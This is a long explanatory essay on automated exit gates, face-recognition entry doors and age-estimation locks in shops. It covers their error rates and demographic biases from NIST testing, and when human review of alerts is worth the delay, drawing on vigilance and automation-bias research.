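Rowley (2025) argues for removing the gates in the opinion piece *'It's quite a triggering experience'*, and quotes a Coles customer named Annette, who has complex post-traumatic stress disorder and struggles in confined spaces. She had gone in for a cold Coke, found none and tried to leave through the self-service area, but the gate stayed shut. "Everyone was looking at me and it wouldn't let me out," she said. Another person told Rowley that they had spent a long time teaching their son to scan, pay and move out of people's way, and that a gate he was not allowed to touch went against all of it.

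Readers described other cases under the article. One found the gate shut after an employee at a staffed till in Woden, Canberra, had scanned all of his large family shop. The employee with the switch was talking to somebody on the far side of the store, and the customer says he waited two minutes before shouting to him. Another reader wrote of having a "bad sensory day" and pulling the gates apart in a panic. A third described a man with a trolley full of unpaid goods who screamed at a young employee until the employee opened the gate. If that account is accurate, the closed gate exposed the employee to the thief's aggression.

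Seniors Discount Club's *Coles' new 'Smart Gates' allegedly crush shopper* reprints a wheelchair user's social media account from January 2024. According to the customer, their ten-year-old son passed through first, then the gate "slammed shut", hit the customer's arms and stopped the wheelchair. It reopened after about a second. The customer was frightened and in pain but reported no injury. Another shopper said a gate had closed on a pram. A woman wrote that her mobility scooter was wider than the opening, so two or more employees had to free her each time, although she had always paid.

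Coles told Rowley that it had reviewed the gates and that they met every requirement of Australia's Disability Discrimination Act. It said the gates have sensors and detectors, and that staff are "always available" to open them for people who are only browsing. In response to the wheelchair incident, it said that the technology reopens a gate to avoid closing on customers, that it was concerned by the account and that it was trying to identify the store.

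Both sides may be right, because a gate can meet every written requirement and still hit somebody when a sensor fails, and staff can be officially available but out of earshot. EN 13637, the European standard for electrically controlled exits, excludes systems intended for severely disabled people, because their needs vary so much that the buyer and manufacturer should agree on the performance separately. Stores that install one type of gate everywhere have not adapted it to each customer's needs. Coles's reply to Rowley also leaves out what the gates do in a power cut or a fire, which is the most important thing about them.

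It is also uncertain how the gate decides whom to let out. Rowley writes that after a payment, it works out which customer should walk out next. One reader objected that a disabled shopper who needs a long time to pack a rucksack will never be next. Another claimed to know that employees at a Sydney store operate the gates with a button, without any AI. If so, the gates at that store stay shut when no employee is there to press the button, and better tracking would not help.

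### Gates that read receipts

British supermarkets have used a simpler method. Retail Gazette's *As shoplifting soars, will self-checkout barriers become the norm?* explains that Sainsbury's customers scan a receipt at the gate, while the gates at Morrisons open when the till registers a payment. Retail Gazette's *Morrisons adds barriers to its self-service tills* (2023) confirms that Morrisons does not require a receipt. A receipt gate does not need ceiling sensors or have to track shoppers, and a family can leave together with one receipt if the gate stays open long enough.

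An exit gate can hold people who have done nothing wrong. In *The supermarket that holds you in* (The Irish Times, 2023), a reporter mistook the gate at a Sainsbury's for a broken automatic door, looked for a button, found none and began to climb over. Staff appeared at once to stop him. Grocery Gazette quotes a shopper who complained that anyone who buys nothing has to wait for security staff, unless there is another customer to follow out.

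Manchester Metropolitan University reported that 25 Sainsbury's stores in Manchester had receipt barriers, and that customers complained of feeling trapped and of other people slipping through behind them. The Fallowfield store said that its stock losses were among the highest in the city and that the barriers were permanent. It did not yet know whether they had reduced losses, but hoped to find out within the next financial year.

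Aldi has since tried receipt gates at a handful of stores in Victoria, Australia. At Northland, a shopping centre in Melbourne, the scanner repeatedly failed, leaving a line of customers unable to get out. One of them said that the machines "scan worse than the original Myki reader", a reference to the city's travel card. A broken receipt scanner holds up everyone in line, whereas a ceiling sensor that loses track of a customer holds up only that customer.

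### Designs that let people out

A time limit is the cheapest protection. Supermarket gates could follow the American rule for delayed exits, under which the door opens within 15 seconds and nobody can cancel the countdown. The Woden customer waited two minutes. Fifteen seconds gives an employee time to walk over and speak to the customer. If nobody comes, the store would sometimes lose groceries to a thief, but thieves can already get out by paying for one cheap item.

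A school lockdown needs a different limit, because doors that unlock automatically during an attack could be disastrous. The doors could stay locked against entry for as long as staff need. The plan should require a named person in the building to confirm the lockdown within a minute or two. If nobody does, the system should leave the doors as they are and phone people until someone answers. Once the lockdown is cancelled, the system should immediately unlock everything and tell everyone who received the first message.

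The trapped person also has to be able to reach the release. Coles has a manual release, but an employee carries it. The American code requires a button on the inside, within five feet of the door, under a sign and connected directly to the power supply. An exit button on a supermarket gate would let anyone in a panic leave. It would also let thieves out, but it could sound a bell and alert staff when pressed.

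A lock that still has power but has lost its connection to the server may keep following the last command it received. If a false lockdown starts just before the network fails, nobody in the office can cancel it. Each door controller should therefore return to its normal state when it has received no signal for a set time, unless a person on site has confirmed the lockdown. An outer school door can normally be locked from the street and open from inside, while a shop gate should normally be open.

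The same choice arises when information is missing. The supermarkets' gates stop shoppers who have no recorded payment. A store could instead close the gate only when a camera at the till has recorded an item going into a bag unscanned and staff have checked the picture. The gate would then stay open if the system lost track of a shopper. This would allow more theft by people who never approach a till, and the detectors also make mistakes. In Shellharbour, south of Sydney, a Woolworths checkout camera mistook a man's daughter for an unscanned grocery item, according to the Illawarra Mercury.

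Stores can often lock the goods without locking in the customer. Coles's trolley locks stop the wheels if nobody has paid at a register. A customer whose trolley locks by mistake is embarrassed and may have to leave the shopping behind, but can still walk out if there is a fire. Leaving is harder for someone who leans on the trolley to walk or has a child in its seat. At its Highpoint West store in Melbourne, Coles has tested locked cosmetics cabinets, which staff open remotely after checking the aisle on camera, and baby formula shelves that weigh their contents and alert staff when too many tins are taken at once. If these systems make a mistake, a customer may be unable to buy a lipstick or an employee may come to check the shelf.

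## Face recognition that refuses entry

Since the late 2010s, some American convenience stores have had doors that use face recognition to keep out known thieves. Software compares the face of each person outside with a stored list and leaves the door locked if it finds a match. These doors have to identify people, whereas the exit gates in Australian supermarkets track shoppers without identifying them.

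### From a face to a match

A detector first finds the face in the picture. A second program then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template. Engineers train this program to produce similar templates from photographs of the same person and different templates from photographs of different people. The software compares the new template with each stored one, gives each pair a similarity score and treats any score at or above the threshold as a match.

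Real templates usually hold hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the comparison. Suppose the person at the door has the template (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) and the list contains face A (0.64, 0.60, 0.48) and face B (0.48, −0.60, 0.64). A common method multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results:

- A: 0.60 × 0.64 + 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.998
- B: 0.60 × 0.48 + 0.64 × (−0.60) + 0.48 × 0.64 = 0.211

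With a threshold of 0.80, the software matches the person to A. A stranger who happened to score 0.81 against A would match too.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software that suppliers submit. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), some suppliers use scores from 0 to 1 and others use scores up to 10,000, so a threshold that suits one product may be wrong for another, or even for another version of the same product.

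The software can make two kinds of mistake. In a false match, it treats two different people as the same person. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise two pictures of one person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. Which mistake does more harm depends on the kind of list.

| | Watch list (refuse these faces) | Allow list (admit only these faces) |
|---|---|---|
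| False match | An innocent customer stays outside | A stranger gets in |
| False non-match | A listed person gets in | An employee or pupil stays outside |

Blue Line Technology, the Missouri company behind the convenience store doors, sells both systems that keep unknown people out and systems that let them in. Its software sorts faces into known, unknown and alert. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Blue Line Technology introduces First Line Facial Recognition* describes a version that keeps unknown people outside. Biometric Update's *St. Louis-based high school installs facial recognition system* reports a similar arrangement at St. Mary's High School, where the doors unlock for pupils, staff and regular visitors whose faces the system recognises. A shop's doors have to admit unknown people, because the software won't recognise most customers.

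### List size

Let m be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people. It compares a customer who is not on the list with each of the N faces that are, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ

which is close to N × m when the result is small. The table shows how many of 1,000 innocent customers would match somebody.

| Faces on the list | One false match per 100,000 comparisons | One false match per 1,000,000 comparisons |
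|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 10 |

Sharing lists between shops therefore leads to more wrongful refusals. A shop with 300 customers a night, 50 faces on its watch list and the error rate in the middle column will wrongly refuse about one customer a week. If it shares lists with 19 other shops whose lists are the same length, its list grows to 1,000 faces and it wrongly refuses about 21 customers a week.

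If one listed person also tries to get in each week, and the software recognises listed people 95% of the time, 48% of refusals are correct with the short list and 4% with the long one. Sharing lists would also catch some people other shops had listed, so the 4% figure is a little too low.

Not every product follows the formula. According to NIST, some compare the new face with only part of the list, or adjust each score based on the rest of the list, and their false matches may hardly increase as the list grows. A shop owner can find out whether a product behaves this way only by testing it with a list as long as the one the shop will use.

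### The locked doors at Jacksons

In 2017, Blue Line, founded by three current and former police officers, was testing its facial recognition system at a MotoMart convenience store in the St. Louis area, according to Government Technology's *Trio of Cops Launch Facial Recognition System so They Could Prevent Crimes*. At night, the door opened only if the camera got a good look at the customer's face, and it stayed locked if the customer wore a mask or hood.

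Jacksons Food Stores, an Idaho chain of about 245 convenience stores, then installed the system on Southeast Grand Avenue in Portland, Oregon. Biometric Update's *The next battleground for facial recognition* dates the installation to November 2018. The Seattle Times's *When convenience meets surveillance*, published in July 2019, dates it to about a year before its own publication. By early 2020 Jacksons had the system in three Portland stores and one in Tacoma, Washington.

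A sign by the door told customers to look at the camera, and in Tacoma a recorded voice did too. The system ran from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. and unlocked the door unless something covered the customer's face or the face matched one that the store had flagged after a crime.

A manager had to add people to the store's watch list by flagging their pictures from its cameras, because Blue Line did not connect the list to a criminal database. The software did not record names, and Jacksons said it deleted pictures of customers who were not flagged within 48 hours. KGW's *Jacksons provides more detail on use of facial recognition to enter store* reprints a statement in which the company insisted that this was "NOT an identification system" but a matching system. In NIST's terms, searching a list of faces for the person at the door is identification, even if the list contains no names.

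The manager decided which faces to add to the list, and after that the software controlled the lock. Staff received a notification when a flagged person approached, so an employee could perhaps have opened the door. But the software refused entry without anyone's approval, so staff had at most a veto.

Tom Sawyer, one of Blue Line's founders, told The Seattle Times that more than 20 retail companies using the software had reported 95% fewer police calls and half as much shoplifting. Jacksons said that crime at the Grand Avenue store, from assault to vandalism, had "dropped dramatically". The chain does not release its theft or crime figures, its spokesperson told GeekWire, so outsiders cannot check Jacksons' claim.

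Jacksons also said that the system had not denied anyone entry in its first year. If that is right, the watch list cannot have reduced crime by locking people out. The sign and the camera may have deterred thieves. The store may also have had fewer customers, which normally means fewer thefts. Jason Phebus, a regular who came in at about three in the morning, told KGW that the store used to be packed at that hour and was now almost empty. Some of those who stayed away may just have disliked the camera.

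Phebus himself had trouble getting in. His hat hid part of his face, and he was "yanking on the door" until he moved the hat and looked up. Jacksons presumably did not count this as a refusal, because he eventually got in.

Sawyer's claim that the software had never misidentified anyone is hard to believe. A store with 300 customers a night and only 20 listed faces makes about 2.2 million comparisons a year. Even at one false match per million comparisons, the software would wrongly refuse about two people a year at that store, and Blue Line had many stores. Some of those people would go to another shop, and the company would never hear of them.

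There is still a good argument for the doors. Jacksons said it was testing the system as an alternative to closing the Grand Avenue store, and closing it would shut out every customer. Convenience store work can be dangerous, especially at night. In a video from a store in Yakima, Washington, two masked people run off after Blue Line's system keeps them out.

A store can keep out masked robbers without a watch list, because the software only has to detect whether a face is visible. It can delete the picture as soon as the door opens. A store that used only this check could not mistake one person for another, but it would lose its protection against listed shoplifters who show their faces. It would also need an employee to admit people who cover their faces for medical or religious reasons.

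In September 2020 Portland's council banned private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public from 1 January 2021. Portland City Code gives false identification of women and people of colour as one reason. It defines face recognition as searching for one face among many, so the ban appears not to cover a door that only checks for a visible face, although a court might disagree. According to the episode notes for Kaye's *Banned in PDX*, the ban led a chain with several affected stores to consider closing overnight.

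The ban required Jacksons to stop using the system in Portland, but Larkins Vacura Kayser LLP's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed for two customers, alleges that the chain was still using it there in December 2022. The customers say the system scanned them on 5 January 2021, according to Stoel Rives' *Class Action Suits Targeting Biometric Information Continue to Seek Large Payouts*. Even if these allegations are true, they do not establish that any Jacksons door works this way in 2026. The ban does not apply in Tacoma.

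### A door that estimates age

In Wantage, Oxfordshire, a camera controls the door to a "beer cave", a chilled alcohol room inside the Mellors Fuel Shop. The door is normally locked and opens automatically for anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older (Kennedy, 2025, *UK Fuel Shop Deploys Facial Scanning to Control Alcohol Sales Access*). For other customers, the software alerts staff, who can check identity documents and open the door by hand. The supplier, Innovative Technology, sells the device for £550, or £350 for a smaller version.

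Age estimation is a different task from face recognition, though NIST complains that news reports often confuse the two. The software estimates a person's age from their face without comparing the face with a list. It can get the age wrong, but it cannot mistake a customer for a thief, and the shop does not need to keep the picture. The Wantage system does store the faces of staff so that they can get in, which is an ordinary allow list.

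The legal age for buying alcohol in Britain is 18, so the threshold of 25 leaves a margin of seven years for error. If the estimates followed a bell curve around the true age with a standard deviation of three years, the door would open for about one 17-year-old in 260. It would stay shut for 84% of 22-year-olds, who may legally buy alcohol, and for about one 30-year-old in 20. These customers would have to show an identity document, or wait if no employee was free. That is a minor inconvenience compared with a wrong match on a watch list, because they can prove their age in a few seconds.

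The employee checks only customers who are refused entry, so a teenager who looks 25 gets in unless the cashier notices at the till.

### What the tests show

The best products are very accurate on good photographs. In July 2024, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), software from NEC missed 0.15% of listed people at a threshold where one unlisted person in 1,000 was wrongly matched to someone on the list. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another supplier, claimed first place in most of NIST's latest list-search tests, including one against 12 million people. It also claimed to make over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa and border photographs.

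Shops do not necessarily buy the best product. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a product ranked 112th among more than 350 in a test with border photographs missed 1.08% of true matches at one false match per million. If a school with 600 pupils used it for an allow list, with pictures as good as those in the test, six or seven pupils would have to try again each morning.

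These averages hide large differences between groups. NIST searched a list of about 350,000 people using visa-style photographs of people from four regions. In one example, East Asian women who were not on the list matched somebody on it about 200 times as often as East European women. The list contained 3.4 times as many East Asian as East European women, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. With another product, no group in the comparison had a false match rate more than three times that of East European women.

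False match rates also vary with age. NIST reports that one product wrongly matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 with each other about once in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. If a watch list included ten people from the customer's own group, the young Polish man would have a 0.06% chance of a false match and the older Nigerian woman a 13% chance. If the chance of error were independent on each visit, she would probably be refused within a few visits. If she consistently resembled one listed face, she could be refused every time.

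A group can be a minority on a watchlist and still receive most of the false matches. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a list holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the system wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in ten million. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not on the list were checked against it, about 180 women and eight men would be wrongly matched to someone on it.

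In NIST's tests, false matches are generally more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young. Differences in false non-matches are much smaller. NIST attributes the gaps in false matches mainly to suppliers training their software on too few faces from some groups and not training it to equalise the error rates. It advises owners to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches. Other groups then get fewer false matches than the owner planned for, but the system misses more listed people.

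### Why shop cameras do worse

Most of the search photographs in NIST's tests of group differences are better than a camera at a shop door can record. They were taken with a dedicated camera, in good light and under supervision, and the people in them wore no glasses. Shoppers may arrive in a hurry, at night or in a hat. The shop's stored picture may be just as poor, because it comes from security footage of the incident.

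Camera height is another difficulty. Elliott Data, a reseller, claims Blue Line's software can recognise a face tilted up to 15 degrees away from the camera. If the camera is 1.1 metres above the customer's face and the customer is looking straight ahead, the angle is about 29 degrees at two metres and drops to 15 degrees only at about four metres, where the face is smaller in the picture. Blue Line's website said people did not need to look up, yet the sign at Jacksons told them to look at the camera, and Phebus had to.

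Poor pictures mainly cause false non-matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (2025) gives two examples that affect some people more than others: too little light on dark skin, and a camera not adjusted for very tall or very short people. At an allow-list door, a short employee with dark skin could have to try several times each morning while colleagues get in on the first try.

The effect of poor photographs on false matches is less certain. Some critics say that NIST's photographs are too good for its results to apply to real cameras. NIST replies that the large differences in false matches appear even in good photographs, and that poor ones may increase or reduce them depending on the product. A shop owner should expect the software to miss more thieves than the test results suggest, but cannot tell from those results whether it will make more or fewer false matches.

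### Shops where staff act on the match

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to alert its employees, who decided what to do about a match. The door did not lock automatically. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced an action against the chain and barred it from using face recognition for five years. *Coming face to face with Rite Aid's allegedly unfair use* (FTC, 2023) alleges that the chain failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm that false matches were likely to cause.

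According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused customers who had done nothing wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that an 11-year-old girl was among those searched and that some customers were banned from stores. According to the FTC's complaint, quoted in Meyer (2023), an internal presentation that argued for expanding the programme after its pilot named only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

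False matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. NIST's arithmetic suggests two possible reasons, and both can apply at once. The software may confuse two Black or two Asian faces more often than two white ones. Stores in those areas may also have more Black or Asian people both on the list and at the door, which gives the software more chances to confuse them. An owner who tested the system only in a mainly white suburb would see neither problem.

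Grocery Outlet, a discount chain, now uses a similar method in several stores around San Francisco. KQED's *Grocery Outlet Scans Your Face While You Shop* (2026) reports that software called SAFR Guard alerts employees when someone on a watch list comes in. A postcard-sized sticker on the door tells customers about it. The supplier says the system immediately deletes the face data of everyone who does not match, and that this data never leaves the camera. Shoplifting is a real problem for shops, and in California it was 47.5% higher in 2024 than before the pandemic.

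The table compares these shops with the two kinds of door.

| Place | What the software does | Where a person stands | What a mistake can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacksons, at night | Leaves the door locked after a match | A manager adds faces to the list, but nobody has to approve a refusal | The wrong customer stays outside |
| Fuel shop in Wantage | Opens the door if the estimated age is 25 or more | Staff check everyone else | An adult has to show an identity document |
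| Rite Aid | Alerted employees | Employees decided whether to follow, search or accuse | An employee searches an innocent customer |
| Grocery Outlet | Alerts employees | Employees decide what to do | Depends on the employee |

Unlike a lock, an employee can see that a match is wrong, but an employee can also do things like search a child. A customer wrongly locked out of a Jacksons store would have missed buying a snack and felt insulted, probably with few people watching. The harm at Rite Aid was worse, even though alerts there went through human confirmation first.

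### Getting onto a list and off it

At Jacksons, a manager could flag a person's picture after an incident in the store. Bailey's *Portland approves strictest ban on facial recognition technology in the U.S* reports that the company told The Oregonian, a Portland newspaper, it could deny access to anyone who threatened employees or shoplifted. Grocery Outlet adds people to its watchlist after an incident such as a suspected theft. As described, neither process requires a conviction or even a call to the police.

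The NIST tests do not measure whether the right people are on the watchlist. If a manager flags a customer who forgot to scan one item, or picks the wrong person from the footage, the software will recognise that customer correctly and the refusal will still be unjustified. Better software makes this worse, because it is less likely to miss the customer next time. Biometric Update's *Grocery Outlet stores deploy SAFR facial recognition to ID suspected shoplifters* reports that critics of the system ask how a retailer establishes that an incident took place and how somebody can challenge a wrong entry on the watchlist.

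SAFR Guard's privacy policy allows records of suspected people to be kept for up to 12 months. Blue Line recommended deleting ordinary customers' pictures after 24 to 48 hours, but stores kept those of suspected shoplifters in the database. Audacy's *Fenton company says its technology is helping stores shut the door* reports that an owner with several stores can share flagged faces among them. Lee Hepner, a lawyer who helped write San Francisco's 2019 limits on face recognition by city agencies, says that SAFR Guard builds its list across the retailers that use it. When stores share a list, one store's mistake could affect a customer at the others.

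The shops have said little about how a person can get off a list. KGW emailed Jacksons to ask which crimes led to a ban and whether a person could appeal after a misidentification, but got no reply. Grocery Outlet's customers can use a code on the sticker to ask for the deletion of their data. This is of limited use to someone whom the software confuses with a listed person, because the other person's picture stays on the list. The cameras also scan everyone who enters, so a customer who objects to the scan has to shop elsewhere, which may be difficult for people who depend on a discount grocer.

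A fairer list would store each face with footage of the incident, the name of the employee who added it and an expiry date. A second person would review the footage before the entry took effect. The shop would also need a telephone number on the outside of the door, because a customer refused by the lock cannot go in to ask why.

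## What a human check adds and when it fails

A person who reviews an alert before the system acts can prevent a mistake, but the review takes time, and the reviewer can also reject a correct alert. Rite Aid's employees decided how to respond to every match and still searched innocent customers. An owner considering human confirmation therefore has to estimate how well both the reviewer and the detector will perform.

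### The rule for when a check pays

Suppose the system would otherwise act on every alert at once. Whether it should wait for a person depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that an alert is true
- C, the cost of acting on a false alert
- B, the benefit of acting at once on a true one
- D, the part of B that the delay destroys
- s, the share of false alerts that the person stops
- m, the share of true alerts that the person wrongly stops

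As before, acting at once gains p × B − (1 − p) × C per alert on average. With a check, only a share 1 − s of the false alerts still does harm, and only a share 1 − m of the true ones still brings a benefit, which has shrunk to B − D. The average gain becomes

p × (1 − m) × (B − D) − (1 − p) × (1 − s) × C

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the check pays when

(1 − p) × s × C > p × [(1 − m) × D + m × B]

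The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost through delay and wrong rejections.

In an invented example, p = 0.01, s = 0.95, m = 0.05, C = 1 and B = 100. The left side is 0.99 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.94. If the delay reduces the benefit by 5, the right side is 0.01 × (0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100) = 0.10, and the check is clearly worthwhile. If the delay destroys the whole benefit of 100, the right side rises to 1.00 and the check is no longer worthwhile. The check stops being worthwhile when the loss from delay reaches about 94. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

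| Invented case | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay (D = 5) | 0.94 | 0.10 | Yes |
| The delay destroys the whole benefit (D = 100) | 0.94 | 1.00 | No |
| Short delay, but the person rejects half of the true alerts (m = 0.5) | 0.94 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Short delay, but the person approves everything (s = 0, m = 0) | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| Short delay, and half of the alerts are true (p = 0.5) | 0.48 | 4.88 | No |

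A human check is most useful when nearly all alerts are false. With the short delay, it stops being worthwhile once more than about 9% of alerts are true, because a mistake in this example does little harm compared with the benefit of a justified action. If the action were harsher and a mistake did 25 units of harm instead of 1, the check would be worthwhile even with half of the alerts true (a gain of 11.9 against a loss of 4.88).

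The rule compares checking an alert with acting on it at once, but sometimes the owner should do neither. If only one alert in 1,000 were true, acting at once would lose 0.90 per alert in the first case, whereas acting after a check would gain 0.04. The alerts would then be worth having only because of the check. If the delay also destroyed the whole benefit, the owner should ignore the alerts or switch the detector off. The rule leaves out the reviewer's wages, which belong on its right side. The law may also require a person to be involved, whatever the result.

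The weak point is the assumption that s and m are fixed, because how well people check depends on how tired they are, how often alerts turn out to be true, how good the picture is and what output they have already seen from the machine.

### How long people can watch a screen

The older alternative to an alert is an operator who watches the cameras, but people tend to get worse at detecting rare events over time. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have studied it since the 1940s, when concern about wartime radar operators led to Mackworth's experiments. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, the decline in his two-hour task was most marked after 30 minutes, and later researchers found that it could begin after five. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* puts the usual start within 15 minutes, while Donald (2011), in *Optimal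 Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, gives 20 to 35 minutes. The differences probably come from the tasks, many of which are laboratory tests with simple signals. Donald describes the popular claim that a CCTV operator's attention drifts after 15 minutes as anecdotal, because nobody had linked it to how many events operators detect.

Not all working operators follow the laboratory pattern. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, showed a 90-minute video to 42 people employed full-time in camera surveillance and to 31 novices, and asked them to report four types of behaviour. Detection fell over time among the novices and among the 13 operators who did surveillance as one part of a control room job. Among the 29 specialists, it held steady for an hour and then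 improved. Overall, participants found only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms, although every target was visible on the screen. Tiredness alone cannot explain so many misses, since the specialists got better with time. Operators may be more or less careful at work than in this test, and Donald notes that other tasks at work often take their attention off the screens.

Efforts to keep watchers alert have had modest results. Donald inserted pictures into the video for participants to spot, hoping this would help them notice real events, but detection did not improve significantly. Scantracker, a tool that tracks operators' eyes, warns them when they neglect a camera, stare at one for too long or seem to be losing concentration. In a simulated control room it shortened their visual search but did not help them detect more incidents, according to Marois, Lafond and Tremblay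 (2026), in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*. They then tried it at Quebec City's airport, where operators face a wall of 60 camera pictures. Only four of the ten volunteers used the tool, depending on which shift they worked, and the trial measured workload and opinions instead of missed incidents.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, give two possible causes of the decline. People may become worse at telling a target from everything else, or they may start to demand stronger evidence before they report one. An operator who demands stronger evidence will stop more false alerts but also more true ones, so both s and m rise. An operator who becomes worse at telling true alerts from false ones will stop fewer false alerts, more true ones, or both.

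### Checking alerts that are mostly false

Alerts relieve operators of watching every screen, but checking them is monotonous in a different way. Analysts who guard computer networks sift through large numbers of alerts, most of them false, and *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* likens the work to looking for a needle in a haystack. This comparison does not measure how far the analysts stop trusting their alerts.

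The nearest controlled evidence comes from laboratory tests of face matching, in which people judge whether two photographs show the same person. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger that varied how often the photographs showed different people. Participants missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only 10% were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professional groups.

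True alerts are rare among false ones in a control room, as impostors are at a passport desk. If operators respond to rarity in the same way, they will dismiss more true alerts merely because they see so few. Marois and colleagues cite an estimate that an operator in a local police station meets one critical incident every four days, and true gun alerts in a school are far rarer. In the invented example, a human check is still worthwhile when the person rejects half of the true alerts, but half of the real events then go unanswered, and the owner may not find out.

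Operators may be helped by a reason to take some alerts more seriously than others. Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, built a simulated system that displayed its confidence level to users. When the confidence information was reliable, users had a lighter workload and more spare mental capacity, though a lighter workload does not guarantee better decisions. A raw score can also mislead, as the 90% in the Kenwood complaint may have done. A more useful message would be "of the last 200 alerts like this one at this camera, three were real".

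### Agreeing with the machine

The opposite danger, automation bias, is accepting a machine's answer against the evidence. It tends to be a danger where the machine is usually right, and researchers disagree about how common it is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used people recruited on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who did tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested experts on tasks that were not their own. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that gave experts their usual work, and all four that found no bias were of that kind. (The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so it seems to count one study twice.)

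This is more encouraging for a monitoring centre with trained staff than for a shop, where the person who receives the alert may be a cashier. Experience does not always help. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers matched faces no better than untrained people. However, a German study found that passport officers did better than novices, as specially trained facial examiners reliably do.

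Most people are bad at matching strangers' faces. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* puts the average error rate on standard tests at 10% to 30%. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested how a machine's suggestion affects people's answers. They recruited 129 Americans online and showed each of them 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system and could change their minds. The system was wrong on six pairs, and the researchers truthfully told participants that it was right 92.3% of the time.

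Participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% after seeing the system's answer. They would have done much better by copying the system's answer every time.

| Viewing time | Correct with the system's help | Fall in accuracy, compared with unaided answers, when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 31% |

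When the system was wrong, many participants gave up a correct answer for its incorrect one. They did so mostly when unsure, on 33% of the pairs where they had been guessing compared with 7% of those where they had felt certain. The right-hand column suggests that more time helps people resist a wrong suggestion, but there were only two such pairs at each viewing time and the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same pattern, also without significant results. As far as Hua and colleagues know, none of the participants did this work for a living.

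Mueller and colleagues made the task more realistic. They used 160 pairs, only 16 of which showed different people, and a real system that got every pair right. They told participants that it was over 99.9% accurate in tests. None of the 110 Londoners in the two experiments that provided the system's help matched its score, because they overruled it too often. One group saw the system's similarity score for each pair, while the other saw only its verdict of match or mismatch. The two groups were equally accurate overall. But those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match", which when wrong is the more serious mistake at a border, and were too confident about the pairs that were hardest for the system.

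Studies disagree on whether people who trust automation benefit more from it. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people who trusted automation more gained more from the system's help, but Mueller and colleagues found no such link. In their experiment, the people who were good at matching faces on their own also made the best use of the system's help, which is a reason to test applicants' ability before hiring them to check matches.

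### Three ways a check fails

The person checking may agree too easily. Nearly all travellers carry their own passports, so whoever looks at them has good reason to expect a match. In 2015 Shamima Begum, a London schoolgirl on her way to Syria, left Britain on her older sister's passport. Mueller and colleagues mention her as a prominent example of a mismatch accepted as a match, but they do not say whether a machine was involved, and two sisters may look alike enough to deceive anyone. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, put "same" or "different" on the screen beside each pair of faces. In all three of their laboratory experiments, accuracy fell when the label was wrong.

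Asking reviewers for their own judgement first is a common suggestion, but Hua's participants did that and still changed their minds. It works better if the reviewer cannot change the answer afterwards. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining separate human and machine judgements gave better results than either alone. A control room could more simply send every disagreement to a second person. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* mentions a limit on this, since in an earlier study pairs of people did only as well as their better member, or worse than one would expect if they made different mistakes.

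A reviewer may be willing to disagree with the system but have too little time or too poor an image to do so. ZeroEyes' analysts were supposed to confirm the picture before the clarinet in Florida set off a lockdown, but a few dark pixels would have given them little to go on. Poor images also make people rely more on the machine. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants moved further towards the system's answer when surgical masks covered the faces. A human check may therefore be least independent when the detector is most likely to be wrong. The reviewer needs information the detector did not have, such as the ten seconds of video before the alert, a view from a second camera or a phone call to somebody nearby. The screen should also offer a "cannot tell" option that leads to a mild action, such as sending an unarmed member of staff to look.

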